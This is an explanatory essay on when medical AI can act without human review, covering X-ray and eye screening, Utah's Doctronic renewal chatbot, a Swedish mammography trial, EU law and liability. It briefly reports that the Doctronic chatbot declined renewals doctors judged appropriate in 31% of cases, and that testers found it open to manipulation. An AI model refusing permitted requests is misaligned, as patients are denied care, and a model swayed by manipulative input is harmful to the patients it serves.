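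Screening for a single disease makes it easier to say which misses matter. *Population-scale cross-sectional observational study for AI-powered TB screening on one million CXRs* reports that an AI model missed 1.57% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.85% for radiologists, and that the model missed no tuberculosis cases. The software could report up to 80% of the images alone. This is about the strongest case for autonomy, but a programme that also wanted to find early lung cancer would need to know which abnormalities the model missed.

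### Diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no eye doctor needs to look at the photographs. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result.

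Its sensitivity is well below that of the X-ray software. The FDA based its decision on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, in which sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. About 24% of the participants had the disease, so roughly 4% of the patients the software cleared had it.

The FDA could accept this partly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so a patient whose case is missed gets another chance if they return after a year. That repeat test lowers the cost of an error in the break-even formula. The realistic alternative also differs from the one in a hospital, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination and would often have none without the software. This argument doesn't apply to an insurer whose claims department would otherwise review the claims.

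### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah is closer to the insurer's situation, because the system works in language. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. A renewal costs 4 dollars, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew only medicines on a list of about 190, and it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

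The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a plan to reduce doctors' review of the system's prescription renewals in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, the system passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

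Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving each renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. Doctronic's public figure of 97% agreement appears to count a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. Doctors thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Nonalgorithmic reports that the system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Utah has a plan to let the system work unsupervised but, so far, little evidence about how well that plan works.

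Even if none of the first 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the rule of three would show only that serious errors affect fewer than 0.24% of renewals. That may be good enough for an allergy tablet but not for a blood thinner, which can be dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, made this objection in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The board called for the pilot to stop, but officials kept it going and removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

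People can also try to manipulate a chatbot, which isn't a problem with an X-ray. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. Officials believe the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and about three months into the pilot they had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

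### A trial that kept radiologists involved

The best-known trial of AI in breast screening kept a human reader for every mammogram. The trial randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In one group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them.

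Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

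This saving is much larger than the 8.5% of X-rays that the autonomous software cleared in the Danish hospitals, even though a radiologist still saw every mammogram. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Swedish programme could remove a second reading, which most X-ray departments don't have. But the trial shows that an organisation can save a lot of work while still reviewing every case. An insurer that has two adjusters check its largest claims could start by assigning only one to those the model rates as low-risk. We can't tell from the trial whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, since no group went without one.

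### What the law requires

UK law currently rules out autonomous X-ray reports. Nash and colleagues explain that medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the final report. Software from the company Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously has obtained a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the EU. Plesner and colleagues tested a version of this software.

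Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (relying too much on its output), override the output and stop the system. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

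The high-risk category covers medical devices that need outside certification, along with a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't mention decisions on windscreen or house claims, so the running example probably falls outside Article 14.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's examples include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. A model fine-tuned for one job doesn't necessarily perform a narrow task in this sense. One that only scores job applicants, for example, doesn't qualify because it strongly influences who gets hired. Listed systems that profile people can't use the exemption either,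 and it doesn't apply to medical devices.

The Act originally scheduled the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An organisation relying on either set of dates would need to confirm which is in force.

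Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, affects the insurer more directly. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that it prohibits such decisions in principle, although Nash and colleagues describe it as a right to opt out. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. The UK loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tight limits on decisions that use health data.

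Refusing to pay a family 20,000 dollars after a fire would very likely count as a significant effect. An insurer in the EU would then need one of the exceptions and a person who could reconsider the denial. The insurer couldn't avoid the rule by having an adjuster approve everything the model produces, because European regulators' guidance requires the person to have real influence over the decision. Claimants could therefore be entitled to review even if the model's error rate were below the break-even point, making review a waste of money.

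### Who is liable

Responsibility for an autonomous system's mistakes is still partly unsettled. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology software usually make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision. That makes little sense if no professional saw the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues expect courts to decide much of this.

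The developer of IDx-DR has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses. Doctronic, by contrast, disclaims liability for harm in its terms of service, as the legal scholar Michelle Mello points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah's agreement lets injured patients pursue any legal remedy they have against the company, but it doesn't settle whether the disclaimer would hold up in court.

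The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a family whose insurer wrongly denied their fire claim.

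That family's case would be against the insurer, which owes what it promised in the policy whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer might recover some of its losses from a model's supplier if the contract allows it, but the insurer will find it harder to blame anyone else if it fine-tuned the model itself on its own records.

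### What these systems have in common

In all of these systems, only the routine outcome takes effect without human review. The X-ray software can call an image normal, the eye software can send a patient home for a year, and Doctronic's system is meant to renew a prescription. Anything else goes to a doctor. An insurer could copy this by letting its model approve claims but not deny them. Suppose the model would deny 5,000 of the 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Reviewing all 5,000 denials would cost $20,000 and, if reviewers catch 80% of the wrongful ones, correct 800 errors. The model's other 1,000 errors are wrongful approvals, which cost the insurer money but don't leave a family without a home.

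The operators also accept many unnecessary referrals. The Danish software sent radiologists 309 of 429 normal images, and doctors thought many of Doctronic's referrals were too cautious. This works only if people are available to handle the referrals. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal image may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and they suggest mixing some normal images back in. Adjusters who see only suspicious claims could have the same problem.

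Mistakes can often be caught later. The eye patient returns in a year, a pharmacist can question a renewal, and Nash and colleagues propose letting the doctor who ordered an X-ray ask for a radiologist's opinion. They also want radiologists to report a random selection of the cleared images, as in the audits an insurer would run.

The operators also know roughly who will use the system. Visa centres X-ray mostly healthy people every year, which is why so few of the cleared images were abnormal. An insurer's windscreen claims are similarly predictable in an ordinary year, but not in the week after a hailstorm.

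A fine-tuned claims model can meet most of these conditions if the insurer designs the process around it. It is harder to match the X-ray software's inputs, which come from a machine rather than from someone who wants a particular answer. Doctronic's system has the same problem as a claims model, since a patient who wants a renewal can leave out a symptom. Doctors still approve each renewal, which is part of what makes that system safe, so its record can't yet show what would happen without them.
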